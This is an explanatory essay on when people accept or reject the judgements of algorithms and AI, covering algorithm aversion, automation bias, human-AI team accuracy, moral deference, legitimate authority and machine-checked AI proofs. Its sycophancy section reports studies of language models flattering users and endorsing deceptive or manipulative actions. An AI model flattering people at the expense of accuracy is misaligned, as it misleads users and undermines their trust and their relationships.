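Despite these results, Grove and Meehl wrote in 1996 that most professionals still relied on their own judgement. People were therefore reluctant to use better predictors long before today's AI.

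### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's judgement even when it is at least as accurate as the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants played business-school admissions officers. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each one's later success as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. The study had two stages:

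1. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 predictions and saw the correct answers. Another saw the model's predictions and the correct answers. A third saw both their own results and the model's, and the last group skipped this stage.
2. All participants chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

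The model was the better choice for every group. In these business-school studies, its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with applicants' success, compared with 0.16 for the participants' predictions. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than they did. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 2.49 among people who had seen only its results and 3.04 among those who had seen no results. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

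The business-school model was more accurate than the participants but still often inaccurate. It would have earned an average of $1.78 of the possible $10, so less than a fifth of its predictions were within five percentiles of the correct answer. Over 15 applicants, a participant would see the model miss about 12 and would miss about 13 herself. That difference is easy to overlook, although the model's misses were also smaller on average.

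The effect also appeared when the model's lead was wider. In another task, participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model was wrong by about four places on average and the participants by about eight. People who had seen the model's results were still less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't.

Aversion to the model also depended on how people saw themselves. They were more willing to choose the model's predictions over another participant's than over their own. When a prediction could be off by as much as 20 percentiles and still earn money, people were more confident in their own predictions and less likely to use the model, although their confidence in the model was about the same.

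In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. Even a small permitted adjustment was enough, and allowing larger ones made little difference. An organisation could therefore persuade more of its staff to use an algorithm by letting them change its forecasts slightly, and lose little accuracy.

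### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency in six experiments, giving an algorithm's judgement more weight than the same judgement from a person. In one task, participants estimated somebody's weight from a photograph. They then saw a second estimate, which the researchers attributed either to an algorithm or to other people, and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

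weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice they receive, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. Someone who first says 150 pounds, is advised 170 and settles on 160 scores 0.5. Laypeople moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

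These results conflict less than the two papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants mostly judged algorithms they had not seen make mistakes. In the 2015 experiments, participants who had not seen the model's results were also more confident in the model than in the human forecaster. People can start with a high opinion of algorithms and lower it after seeing one make mistakes.

The choice people faced also matters. Moving an estimate halfway towards advice is easier than letting an algorithm make ten predictions when money depends on them. Logg and colleagues found a weaker preference for algorithms when the alternative was the participant's own estimate rather than another person's. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. Meehl's clinicians were in the same position, since they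 had to choose between the formula and their own expert judgement.

### Perceived ability and personal treatment

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Qin and colleagues tried to explain both tendencies by combining more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants in total, of whether people preferred AI or humans in a particular situation. Coders rated how capable people would consider AI in each situation and how much the task called for personal treatment. People tended to favour AI only when they thought it more capable than a person and saw no need for personal treatment. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that aversion occurs when either condition is missing.

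MIT Sloan lists forecasting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting among the tasks where people prefer AI. Neither task requires considering anyone's personal circumstances, but therapy does, so a client may reject an AI therapist even if she thinks it knows more psychology than a human one.

This account fits the earlier experiments fairly well. Seeing a model make mistakes lowers people's opinion of its ability, while guessing a stranger's weight doesn't require personal treatment. The account also explains a less obvious result from Dietvorst and colleagues. After seeing the model's mistakes, people were often about equally confident in the model and the human forecaster, and most of those people chose the human. That would be expected if people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable.

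The two conditions concern what people believe about AI, and those beliefs can be wrong. People will reject good advice if they wrongly think an AI is worse than a doctor, and accept bad advice if they wrongly think it is better. They can also be mistaken about what personal treatment adds. The college counsellors had met their students, but their predictions were no better than the equation's.

The meta-analysis is limited because coders rated the situations and most comparisons were between different studies. Situations that seem to need personal treatment, such as therapy, often also have high stakes, which could be the reason people are cautious. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) analysed 287 results from more than 119,000 people. It too found that perceptions of AI depended on its capability, but also on its role, the range of its expertise and how human it seemed.

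### Moral objections to AI

Some objections to AI judgements are moral, so greater accuracy may not overcome them. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in which people preferred humans to make moral decisions in medicine, law, the military and driving, even when the machine's decision turned out well. People objected partly because they believed that machines could not fully think or feel. That belief may also help explain why sympathetic messages seem less caring when they are labelled as AI-written.

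Bigman and Gray found that people objected less when the machine only advised a human, or when it seemed more expert or more capable of experience. But none of these changes removed the aversion completely. Some participants apparently cared about who or what made the decision, as well as how well it turned out.

Simon Friis and James Riley tried to separate the two kinds of objection in *Performance or Principle* (2025). According to the abstract in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), objections about performance fade as a technology improves, while objections of principle persist however well it works. Friis and Riley surveyed 2,357 Americans, who gave 23,570 ratings covering 940 occupations. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* gives the main shares:

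- Respondents accepted automation of about 30% of occupations with the AI of the time.
- The share rose to 58% when they imagined an AI that was better and cheaper than a person.
- Support for AI as an aid to human workers was almost universal, at 94% to 96%.

Friis and Riley classified about 12% of occupations as off-limits on moral grounds, including care work, therapy and religious leadership. Far more occupations became acceptable when respondents imagined better AI, so most resistance in this survey was about performance. But respondents were answering about an imagined future, and a parent who accepts the idea of an AI teacher that outperforms a human one may feel differently when their child's school proposes to introduce it.

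Other researchers, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), found firmer opposition. They surveyed representative samples of Americans, and most who opposed AI said that proof of its safety and benefits would not change their minds. People who objected morally to AI in one area, such as art or legal work, also tended to object to it in others.

The two surveys asked different questions. Friis and Riley compared occupations and included people with no objection to AI, while the other result describes only people who oppose AI. So a small group could reject nearly every use of AI on principle while most people changed their minds about many jobs as AI improved.

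### When a team does worse than its better member

Nearly everybody accepts AI as an aid, so a natural compromise is to let AI advise and leave the decision to a person. Ideally, each would correct the other's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested whether this happens in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They found that people with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average somewhat worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

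Which partner was better made a large difference. When people were more accurate than the AI, adding AI tended to improve on both. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to reduce its accuracy. Two of the experiments show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

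Combinations of people and AI did relatively better at creating content, such as text or images, than at making decisions. In most of the decision experiments, a person could accept or reject the AI's recommendation. A writer can keep one good paragraph from an AI draft, but someone deciding whether a hotel review is fake has to give a single answer.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz tested whether AI helps radiologists, who have expertise and may know things about a patient that the software doesn't. They asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's medical history. The history improved the radiologists' assessments, but the AI predictions improved them in some cases and made them worse in others.

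The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of similar patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or about 31%. If the AI's warning is based on the same shadow, the odds should stay at 4 to 9. A doctor who treats the warning as new evidence and multiplies by four again will get 16 to 9, or 64%.

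Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have them work on it together.

### Forecasting which ventures will raise money

A newer study, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), tested human judgement alongside much stronger models. It used 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays for products in advance. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money, so the models could not have seen the results.

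Each model compared every project with every other in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. Together, 346 experienced managers made the same comparisons, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper while being filmed. The researchers correlated each ranking with the amounts the projects raised. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and 0 would mean one no better than chance.

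| Forecaster | Correlation with the final ranking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 |
| Worst investor | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor combined | 0.67 |

Combining the best investor's ranking with the best model's produced a ranking that was less accurate than the model's alone. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which people who check a stronger AI's work add more errors than they remove.

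Averaging two forecasts can also improve them if their errors differ enough. With equal weights, the correlation of the combined ranking is approximately

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2c)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two forecasters' correlations with the outcome and c is the correlation between their rankings. With r₁ = 0.74, r₂ = 0.45 and c = 0.58, the result is 0.67, as in the experiment. (Correlations between the investors' rankings and the top models' ranged from about 0.2 to 0.58.) If c had been below about 0.29, the average would have beaten the model. The investor lowered the combined accuracy because he or she was less accurate than the model and also agreed with it too much to contribute many new insights.

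This is limited evidence about real teams because the researchers combined the rankings afterwards, so no investor saw the model's forecast and decided whether to change it. With only 30 projects, the model's lead over the best investor fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.063). The managers did badly overall but were good at finding the biggest successes. Their top five projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices. A fund that cares mainly about big winners might prefer the managers.

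### Knowing when to overrule

To improve on an AI, a person has to know when it is wrong. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, f the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and h the share of its correct answers that the person spoils. The team's accuracy is then

a + (1 − a)f − ah

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of an AI's mistakes and changes 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the reviewer raises accuracy to 73%. If it is right 90% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to 89.5%, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to change. Out of 1,000 cases, she corrects 40 of the AI's 100 mistakes but changes 45 of its 900 correct answers to wrong ones.

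In general, the reviewer helps only if f/h is greater than a/(1 − a). If the AI is right 90% of the time, she has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, and if it is right 99% of the time, more than 99 times as likely. This would explain why, in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, people tended to improve the results of weaker AIs and worsen those of stronger ones.

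Meehl described a case where overruling a formula is obviously right. The formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this evening because he nearly always does, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. Experts tend to think they have found such exceptions too often. A manager who thinks that an applicant's unusual career makes the hiring formula irrelevant may have spotted something important, or may have found an excuse to trust a first impression. Both feel much the same to her, so she won't learn which of her overrulings help unless she records her decisions and checks how they turn out.

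### Accepting answers that are wrong

The same inability to tell good AI answers from bad ones also leads people to accept bad ones. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's recommendation, or to miss a problem because the system hasn't flagged it, when other available evidence shows the system is wrong.

Expertise does not prevent people from accepting inaccurate AI judgements. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms (breast X-rays), each with a suggestion supposedly from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

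| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

In Agarwal's experiment, radiologists gave AI too little weight on average, while in the second experiment they made serious mistakes by following it. These results are compatible, because someone can trust an adviser too little when it is right and still follow it when it is wrong. Telling people to trust AI more in general would reduce the first kind of mistake but increase the second. The software in the second experiment also gave a definite category instead of a probability, so the radiologists couldn't see which suggestions were doubtful.

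Fluent language makes wrong answers harder to notice. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), participants read language models' answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A detailed answer from a human expert is often a sign of knowledge, because making up details takes effort, but a language model can produce one just as easily when it is wrong.

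Relying on a flawed AI can still be better than relying on oneself. In the forecasting experiment in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), some of the 991 participants used an assistant designed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events happen, while others used a better one. Both assistants improved accuracy by a similar amount compared with a control group. After the researchers excluded one unusual question, the improvement was 41% with the better assistant and 29% with the overconfident one. Participants may have ignored the overconfident assistant's worst advice, or they may have benefited from discussing the question with any capable model.

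People can do worse when they copy an AI's answer that they could have worked out themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and let them consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles wrongly. People consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, they were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people without the assistant when it was right, and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not eliminate this effect. Having the assistant also made people more confident, even on puzzles that it got wrong.

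### Models that agree with their users

People are particularly likely to accept a wrong answer that they already believe. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found it in five leading chatbots and traced part of it to training on people's ratings. Raters sometimes prefer a well-written answer that supports their opinion to one that corrects it, so this training can reward agreement.

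In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that the model had become too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. Users who noticed the flattery disliked it, but most flattery is harder to notice than praise for an obviously bad idea.

Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of AI flattery in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering responses about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering responses as better and trusted the model more.

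Flattery can weaken both causes of aversion that Qin and colleagues identified. A model that agrees with a user seems capable because she thinks her own opinion is correct, and one that discusses her circumstances at length seems to treat her as an individual. She may therefore accept its advice on personal questions, where people usually prefer a human, even though the advice is no more accurate.

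### From formulas to chatbots

Many of the classic experiments used simple formulas, so their results may not apply to current language models. Meehl's formulas were consistent by design, which gave them much of their advantage over people. A language model's conclusion can change when the user rewords the question, so only experiments on the particular task can establish whether it will beat an expert.

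Over-acceptance may be a bigger problem with chatbots than with formulas, at least where mistakes take a long time to appear. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the correct answer immediately after each prediction, so every mistake was visible. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract may never learn that the answer was wrong, and if she objects to something, the chatbot can explain or apologise. She therefore has fewer reasons to lose confidence in it than the participants had to lose confidence in the model.

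Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants in two decades of experiments on consumers, and found evidence that attitudes are changing. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to the alternative, by 0.21 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen person judging AI would still give a higher rating than one judging the alternative about 44% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance to AI depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

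Moral objections are more likely to carry over from formulas to chatbots, because they don't depend on the kind of machine. The difficulty of combining human and AI judgement probably carries over too, since overruling any adviser improves accuracy only if the person is right more often than the adviser in the cases they overrule. That becomes harder as models improve, unless people get better at spotting the remaining mistakes.

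How a system presents its answers can help people judge when to rely on it. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Camuffo and others in which the design of an AI system affected whether users examined its suggestions critically or passively delegated the decision. Steyvers and colleagues changed only the wording of a model's explanations, making them sound less certain when the model gave its answer a lower probability. People then became better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. This works only if the model usually gives lower probabilities to its wrong answers. It doesn't help with mistakes that a model makes with complete confidence, like those of Bhatia's puzzle solver on easy boards.

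## When is it reasonable not to follow an AI that knows more?

People who overrule an AI that is nearly always right usually make its decisions less accurate. But someone who accepts that an AI knows more can still have a good reason not to follow its recommendation. The AI's forecast may not be enough to determine what they should do, its developers may have given it the wrong goal, or the decision may belong to somebody else.

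### A forecast does not settle a decision

Suppose an AI correctly tells a patient that she has a 20% chance of having a disease, meaning that 20 out of every 100 patients like her have it. She must choose whether to start an unpleasant treatment before any test can confirm the disease. She could end up having treatment she didn't need or leaving the disease untreated.

Let p be the probability of disease, F the cost to her of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each compared with the right decision. If she has the treatment, the only possible mistake is a false alarm, so her expected cost is (1 − p)F. If she declines it, the only possible mistake is a miss, so her expected cost is pM. Treatment is better when

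pM > (1 − p)F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is her decision threshold. A patient who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 1/10, or 10%, so she should have the treatment. One who thinks a miss is twice as bad has a threshold of 1/3, or about 33%, so she should decline it. Both believe the same correct forecast. If the AI recommends treatment to everyone whose risk is above 10%, the second patient can refuse without disputing its forecast.

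The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. The court should therefore acquit even if an AI correctly estimates that the defendant is 80% likely to be guilty.

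The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists face this choice too. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to judge whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal impurity than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk.

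Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. An AI could do the same by giving the patient the 20% figure and recommending nothing. Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Heather Douglas gave a concrete example in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Pathologists studying whether dioxin causes cancer in rats looked at the same liver slides and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Someone who worries more about missing a hazard has a reason to count the doubtful slides as tumours. If developers train an AI on such labels, its forecasts will partly reflect how cautious the pathologists were.

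However, a patient's threshold gives her no reason to doubt the forecast, and it matters only for a limited range of risks. Both patients would have the treatment at a 50% risk and decline it at 5%. Better information can move many forecasts out of that range. Suppose a new test divides 100 patients with a 20% risk into 25 with a 74% risk and 75 with a 2% risk. Both patients would have the treatment if they were in the first group and decline it if they were in the second. An AI could also ask each patient how she weighs the two mistakes and apply her threshold, which would leave her with less reason to reject its recommendation.

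### When the AI has the wrong goal

Judges in the United States often decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to train an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. New York law required judges to consider only this risk. The researchers then simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk. With the same number of people in jail, failures to appear fell by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear.

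Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them, so a direct comparison was impossible. Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using the fact that the court assigned cases to judges almost at random and some judges were more lenient than others:

1. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, because they knew how those cases turned out.
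2. The algorithm chose which of these defendants to jail as well, until it was jailing as many people as the stricter judges did.
3. They compared the results with those of the stricter judges. The algorithm's choices prevented more failures to appear.

The judges might still have had goals that the algorithm left out. A judge may release a man who is unlikely to hurt anyone, even if he is likely to miss his court date, or she may want to avoid widening racial disparities in jail. An algorithm that only predicts court appearances could then seem better than the judge merely because it doesn't account for her other goals.

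Kleinberg and colleagues called this problem omitted-payoff bias. They tested for it by checking whether releasing defendants in the algorithm's order would increase other kinds of harm, and found that it could reduce every category of crime they measured, including violent crime. When they also stopped the algorithm from jailing a larger share of black and Hispanic defendants than the judges had, nearly all of the improvement remained.

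These tests can cover only goals that can be measured with the available data. A judge might release a mother because her children would otherwise go into care, but court records may not mention the children. The study therefore makes it less plausible that judges' other goals explain the gap, but doesn't rule it out. A judge who overrules the algorithm for another goal should at least be able to name that goal, so that somebody can check whether her decisions serve it.

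Sometimes it is clearly reasonable not to follow an AI because it predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. The program predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost and used this as a measure of need. But the health system spent less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated their need. Correcting this would have raised the share of black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. More accurate cost predictions would not have solved the problem, because cost was a poor measure of need.

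### Who has the right to decide?

An AI could forecast perfectly and share a city's goals, and still have no right to govern it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know that a patient needs an operation, but she has no right to operate if he refuses.

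Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others. But he argues that power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that no choice of expert rulers would meet this standard. For example, critics could reasonably suspect that educated people share undetected biases. They could also suspect such biases in an AI that one company trained.

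Accuracy still matters to Estlund, who defends democracy partly because it tends to make better decisions than choosing at random. So he can't treat it as irrelevant that an AI would govern far better than voters do, but he claims that better results alone don't justify giving it authority.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that someone has legitimate authority over you if following their instructions would help you act better on the reasons you already have than deciding for yourself would. Their instruction then replaces your own weighing of those reasons. This authority can vary with what a person knows. In Raz's example, an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, even if most other people are. Similarly, an AI could have authority over most patients about which drugs are dangerous to combine.

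On Raz's account, it is reasonable to follow an accurate AI only if it helps people act on their own reasons. An AI that applied a 10% threshold to a patient whose own threshold was 33% would fail this test. Raz also excludes matters where it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. An AI might predict happy marriages better than anyone, but most people would still want to choose whom to marry.

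Raz explains well when it is wise to follow an AI, but he explains less well what would give anyone the right to impose the AI's decisions. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that a financial expert isn't entitled to an investor's obedience just because the investor may do better by following the expert's instructions. An investor who ignores them may be foolish, but she doesn't wrong the expert.

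John Danaher applies this debate to machines in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means rule by algorithms. He worries that people will no longer be able to understand or take part in decisions that bind them. Residents can read a planning committee's reasons and challenge them at a meeting, but they can't do this with a system nobody understands. Refusing to use such systems would mean giving up better decisions. Danaher also doubts that human oversight would solve the problem, because the overseers may not understand the systems either.

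A legislature could vote to use an algorithm, publish its goal, let people appeal its decisions, and keep the power to withdraw it. This largely answers Estlund's question, because the algorithm's authority would come from the vote, not from its expertise. It doesn't fully answer Danaher's objection, because legislators could keep renewing a system they can't judge.

### Moral deference

People often think it is fine to defer to a doctor about a drug but strange to defer to anyone about right and wrong. Alison Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, gives the example of Eleanor, who comes to believe that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend tells her so. Hills accepts that Eleanor may know this, but argues that she doesn't understand why it is wrong. Someone with moral understanding can explain the reasons and apply them to new cases, such as eating fish, but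 Eleanor would have to ask her friend again.

In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath calls the apparent strangeness of moral deference a puzzle for moral realists. If there are moral facts and some people know more of them than others, it is hard to see why anyone shouldn't defer to those people, as they would to a weather forecaster. One possible explanation is that there is no independent way to check moral judgements, so people can identify a moral expert only by relying on their own moral views.

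David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) argues that people who must act under moral uncertainty should reduce the risk of wronging others, which can mean following a more reliable adviser. Suppose a minister keeps supporting wars that she later regrets, while a colleague opposes them for reasons she eventually accepts. If she must vote on another war tonight and still can't see what is wrong with it, her wish to understand the issue for herself is a poor reason to risk other people's lives.

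Enoch's argument is persuasive when other people would suffer from a mistake and there is no time to think. It also partly answers McGrath, because the minister can use her own later opinions to judge her colleague's reliability. That test is weaker with an AI that talks to her every day, since it might have changed her opinions instead of anticipating them. When there is more time, she can ask the AI for its best argument and judge that, which gives her some of the understanding that Hills values.

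### Results that people can check

People have the clearest reason to accept an AI's conclusion when they can check it without trusting the AI. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all written by an unreleased model. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

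OpenAI provided many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. People have to check the rest, and problems appeared almost immediately. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. According to Mowshowitz, the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others.

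After the withdrawals, 719 manuscripts remained. On November 29, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share of main results with Lean proofs at about 42%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Although the same model produced all the manuscripts, readers have much better reason to accept the theorems whose proofs a computer has checked.

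Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Those failures don't affect the machine-checked results, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many attempts came before it. But to judge an unchecked proof, a reader needs to know how often the model presents a faulty proof as complete. The reader can't work out that rate from three withdrawals, because nobody has examined all the other manuscripts.

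### What a machine check establishes

Even a successful check can establish less than it seems to. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

which is never negative when x is at least −1. They describe a user who gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0 the faulty one gives −1, while the polynomial equals 1. The model produced a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so the check confirmed the theorem although the user's own proof was wrong.

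Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One step in the written paper limits the size of a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in Lean needs five and is therefore weaker. They say the Lean check doesn't show that the written proof is right, but they don't claim that it is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). A mathematician who needs only the final theorem can rely on the Lean check, but one who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step separately.

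The Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, tested this kind of acceptance on a much larger scale. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. A day later, the people who develop Lean and its main mathematical library declared full confidence in it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that the proof met:

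1. The formal statement of the hypothesis was correct. Experts had already examined it.
2. The code compiled without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proved exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Several independent programs accepted the proof itself.

These checks don't depend on Claude's honesty or competence, and bugs in the checking software are unlikely to cause errors. Programmers have written versions of Lean's checker in several languages, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

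Mathematicians can therefore reasonably accept the theorem before anybody understands the proof, but they lose something if nobody ever does. Terence Tao said in March that people value such problems partly because solving one should require new mathematics or a new connection between fields (quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture simplified his work, but he doubted that anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's summary of a Financial Times report (2026). The proof also needed checking at the time.

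Software also can't decide whether a theorem means what its promoters claim. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private for about a month before releasing it. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, calls the announcement a publicity stunt. It objects that OpenAI described one construction as completing the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles, although the construction has no Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. This is one critic's opinion, but only people who understand the physics can judge it.

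### Relying on a track record

People usually have to act on advice before they can check it. A city can't wait to see whether a flood warning was correct before it evacuates, but it can look at how often the forecaster's earlier warnings came true. AI forecasters now have good records on questions about the next few months, which gives people a reason to accept their new forecasts on similar questions.

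A track record is much weaker support when the new question is different. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. (There are seven of these famous problems, each with a $1 million prize.) OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result in September. Superforecasters then gave a 10% chance that another of the problems would be solved by the end of the year, Understanding AI reports, and the Riemann proof followed in November. Anyone who made both forecasts gave the two events together a probability of 0.05 × 0.10, or 1 in 200. Critics naturally pick out the few questions in thousands that even excellent forecasters will get badly wrong, but these errors fit forecasters' habit of underestimating AI progress, so their success on other subjects is a poor reason to trust them on this one.

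Officials often ignore forecasters even on subjects where their record is good, partly because a probability alone is hard to use. Telling the Future points out that a decision maker also needs to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. A minister told there is a 30% chance of a fuel shortage still doesn't know whether releasing reserves would prevent it. Forecasters have much less of a record on that kind of question, so it may be reasonable for her to give their answer little weight. AI could help by comparing many options quickly and cheaply, but it would still have to show that its comparisons are accurate.

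Officials may also have a different threshold for acting from the public's. If an unexpected flood would cost a city nine times as much as a needless evacuation, the city should evacuate when the chance of a flood exceeds 10%. But if the mayor expects equal blame for either mistake, her threshold is 50%, so she won't order an evacuation when a correct forecast puts the chance at 30%. A better forecast won't change her mind unless it puts the probability above 50%.

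There is evidence that voters create such incentives. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. A politician may therefore understand a good forecast and still ignore it.

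### Shared aims

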